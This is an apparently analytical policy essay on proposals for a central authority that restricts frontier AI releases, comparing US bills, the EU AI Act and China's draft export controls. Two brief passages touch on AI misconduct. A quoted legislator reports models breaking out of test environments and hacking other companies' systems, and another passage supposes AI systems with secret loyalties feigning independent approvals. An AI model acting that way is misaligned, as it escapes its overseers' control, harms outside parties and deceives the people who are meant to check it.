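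Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the president, imagines a president who gives his own party's campaign staff the newest model before an election and denies it to the other party, or who delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The free-market James Madison Institute has the same worry about whichever administration inherits such a power. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

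The Center for American Progress would let a president impose a temporary restriction on a model, provided that the president disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it. This is much better than restricting a model by confidential letter. But courts may struggle to review a decision based on secret test results, and attackers could learn what the model can do if the results were published.

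A regulator also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release will be weak if the agency cannot keep up with new models. It suggests that, because there are about five leading laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent of the companies than a new industry of private testers. PBS's report suggests, however, that government testers might be less independent of the president.

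### An international agency

An international agency would be harder for one president to misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Choussat cites as a model, was founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted. It inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them, and it depends on governments to declare what they have. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency can report violations to the Security Council, where five countries have the veto that Baruch tried to remove.

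For AI, such an agency could inspect computing centres and monitor chip sales. Processing the models itself, as Choussat's proposal requires, would be harder because governments would have to send their most valuable software to an office staffed by their rivals. A more modest international role has some support. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

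### A joint American and Chinese monopoly

Choussat expects the American and Chinese governments to run the central authority together. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* he compares this to the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. That agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, is a more encouraging precedent than the Baruch Plan because the superpowers only had to agree that fewer countries should have nuclear weapons, without having to trust each other with their own. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might be nuclear powers by 1975, but only nine are today.

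Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on the same shared interest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Choussat works. The nonproliferation part of their strategy has three elements:

- **Compute security:** governments keep track of advanced AI chips, license their sale and stop smuggling, possibly with chips that report their location.
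- **Information security:** developers and governments protect model weights and important research from theft.
- **AI security:** developers build in safeguards against malicious use, and check the customers who want dangerous capabilities.

This strategy is less centralised than Choussat's proposal, and therefore easier to start, because each government would supervise its own developers and no single body would process every model. The first two elements would be useful even if nobody could make a released model safe. But the strategy would leave smaller countries dependent on whichever supplier they trusted more, and it depends on both powers restricting their own companies. Beijing has so far let developers such as Moonshot AI publish their models' weights.

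### What the law allows in December 2026

No American law yet creates a regulator with power over AI releases, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to central processing. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as they would under Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

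The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the public or even the company's own staff could use them. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties for violations. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. That is about three times as long as the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which is roughly half a year, so dangerous capabilities could spread to free models before the rules applied.

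Hashim and colleagues don't discuss open weights. A requirement to get approval before release should cover an American company that wants to publish weights, because publishing them is a release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later substantial changes (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That definition applies however a company distributes the model, but it becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. If algorithms double in efficiency each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, far below the threshold.

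The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. Once a model is on the European market, the Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those that pose what it calls systemic risk. The Commission can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous open-weight model, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

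China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and gives open-source exports a simpler licence, so it would interfere least with the open releases that are American officials' main concern. China separately requires companies to register many public chatbots before launch, but those checks focus heavily on political content.

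| Measure | Status | Could it require restrictions before release? | Does it reach open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Partly; officials could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding standards | Probably, for American developers |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes; release needs approval | Probably, for American developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes; even before internal use | Probably, for American developers |
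| US export controls | In force; used against Anthropic in June | In practice, but on doubtful legal grounds | Probably before publication; widely published software is exempt |
| EU AI Act | In force | No approval needed; the Commission can act once a model is on the market | Yes, but not copies already downloaded |
| China's draft export list | Draft | Only for deployment abroad | Lightly, through simpler licences |

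American export rules exempt published software, so they may not cover a company that has already released a dangerous model to everybody, even though they do cover one that keeps the model on its own servers.

### Would the rulers look after everyone else?

Any authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could also mistreat them. Choussat accepts this but argues that people might still live well. He expects superintelligent AI to make goods and labour so plentiful that a ruler could support everyone for a tiny share of his wealth, so a few rulers with a slight preference for other people's happiness would be enough. As a rough illustration, paying 8 billion people $100,000 a year would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world economy now produces. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, the same payment would take less than 1% of it.

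One objection is that generous rulers would lose out to selfish ones, who could spend everything on growth and weapons. Choussat answers that the United States is far stronger than North Korea but doesn't attack it, because North Korea could do terrible damage in return. In the same way, a generous ruler with a similar weapon could threaten to use it against any fellow ruler who tried to get rid of the public.

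A commenter on the post reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that cheap offensive weapons are a good thing as long as small groups can hurt the powerful but not defeat them. The commenter wrote that people also have an urge to dominate others, which in many is much stronger than generosity. On this account, ordinary people gained political rights when guns let a peasant kill a knight. Being economically useful had never protected them, since a slave can be useful. The commenter saw North Korea as a warning, because its rulers can threaten the world while its citizens can't threaten their rulers. Inequality of money matters too, the commenter argued, because the rich try to turn money into power.

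Choussat disputed the history. China had gunpowder by the ninth century, and rebels overthrew its rulers more than once, but it remained a monarchy for another thousand years. Canada and the countries of Europe have arguably been more stable democracies than the heavily armed United States. He thought democracy spread because the industrial revolution made ordinary people's work more valuable. But he conceded the point about North Korea and admitted he had given too little weight to rulers who actively want bad outcomes. He now thought the result would be pockets of generosity and pockets of oppression.

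That concession weakens his argument considerably. Suppose five rulers share control, each governs a fifth of the world, and each has a 20% chance of being cruel. The chance that at least one of them is cruel is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

Weapons that protect a generous ruler from the other rulers would also protect a cruel one. The claim that "a few altruists are enough" is true only if the altruists can help people who live under other rulers. Choussat also suggests that superintelligent systems could enforce agreements between rulers almost perfectly, but that would make an agreement not to interfere in each other's territory almost unbreakable.

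Choussat's explanation of democracy creates a second problem for him. If people won rights because their work was valuable, AI that does all the work removes the reason for those rights. Oil-rich autocracies suggest what might follow, since their governments depend less on most people's labour. Qatar and Kuwait provide generous benefits to citizens, but far less to the foreign workers who make up most of their populations. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became very rich while much of the population stayed poor. Choussat's hopeful outcome is therefore possible, but it depends on who is in charge and whom they count as their own people.

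The commenter's alternative is worse as a practical plan. A peasant with a gun can aim at one knight, but someone who releases a pathogen kills his neighbours as well as his rulers. The risk that somebody uses such a weapon also rises with the number of groups that have one. People can threaten rulers without weapons of mass destruction. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them against governments or occupiers. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Many of the nonviolent campaigns won because soldiers, officials and workers stopped cooperating with those in power.

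This suggests making the authority's power depend on many people's cooperation. One proposal is a wide chain of command, in which orders to use the most dangerous systems would have to pass through many people who could refuse, so no small group could use those systems alone. During the Cuban missile crisis, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree. A wide chain of command doesn't give anyone a weapon, so it avoids the main danger of the commenter's plan.

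Requiring many people to approve the authority's decisions has weaknesses. Rulers choose whom to appoint and can replace people who object. They could also replace people with AI systems, and if those systems had secret loyalties, decisions might appear to need many independent approvals when they didn't. Needing many approvals also slows the authority down in an emergency. The rules could differ by type of decision. For example, a single inspector might be able to pause the release of a model, while any use of force would need agreement from a large group that the rulers didn't select.

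Choussat suggested a compromise between his view and the commenter's. Most people would have AI representatives to bargain for them, an idea he took from the policy writer Seb Krier. The government would step in only to enforce contracts and protect basic rights. The representatives would help people settle many ordinary disputes, but they would offer little protection against the government if it supplied them or could switch them off.

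### Who keeps the unrestricted models?

The authority and the developers would still have the full versions of the models they restricted. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would give a few companies and governments a large and lasting advantage over everyone else. He added that if AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, that advantage becomes more dangerous, and ambitious people will compete harder to seize it. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models and build defences.

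Howard's objection applies directly to Choussat's proposal, which assumes the AI is extremely powerful. But Howard's remedy depends on defence keeping up with attacks, since punishing harmful uses afterwards would do little about a pandemic. Restricting fewer capabilities would reduce the inequality Howard describes. So would ending each restriction automatically unless the authority could show it was still needed.

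A rule that applies only to public releases may encourage secrecy, because a company barred from selling a model can still use it. If a restricted model made research 50% faster than the public version did, and the authority held it back for a year, its developer would make 18 months' worth of progress while everyone else made 12. AI research is one of the fields Choussat wants to restrict, so an authority that ignored internal use would leave the best-equipped researchers unrestricted.

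Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants more examination of models before both internal and external use. Hashim and colleagues describe such a requirement in only one of the three American proposals, the SAFE AI Act. Evaluators inside a company would see more than outsiders do, but they would have to watch its everyday research, because a developer may start using a model long before considering it finished. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover much of this work.

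Nobody would check the authority the way it checks companies. If its own staff used the unrestricted models for intelligence or policing, a law written for companies might not cover that use. To oversee it, an independent court or legislature would need access to records of how the authority used its own models and what it decided about everyone else's.

### When a company or country refuses

A government can fairly easily enforce restrictions on a domestic company that runs its models on its own servers. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos on the evening the June order arrived, according to Fortune (2026), even though lawyers doubted it was valid. Deliberate violations of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. A company that disagrees with an order can sue, and one customer sued over the June order within two weeks. A restriction with a weak legal basis may therefore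 last only until someone challenges it.

A fine gives a large company more choice. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. That is enough to change most decisions, but a company that expected to earn more by releasing the model could pay the fine or leave the European market.

Foreign companies are harder to control. In January 2025, the US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist that restricted its access to American technology. The company later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The government could also ban American cloud services from hosting such models, but individuals could still download them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, but smuggling weakens controls on them. At hearings in early December 2026, members of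 Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, Hashim and colleagues report.

If a whole country refused to comply, the authority could try sanctions, sabotage and finally force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a similar escalation between rival states, from spying and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect the threat of it to deter any state from trying to dominate the others with AI. Such measures have had mixed results against nuclear programmes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite heavy pressure. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, which damaged the programme but could not remove the knowledge behind it. Bombing would do even less against a trained model, since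 its owner could have copies elsewhere. Force would therefore have to be used before training finished, when there would be the least evidence that the model was dangerous.

Acheson's objection to Baruch's punishments applies to the largest countries. Nobody could force the United States or China to submit a model without risking nuclear war, so the authority could bind them only while they agreed to it. Choussat proposes that the authority build superintelligence first and use that lead to strip everyone else of dangerous capabilities. Until then, it would have no decisive advantage over a major power that refused, and AI systems well short of superintelligence might already be able to help people make weapons.
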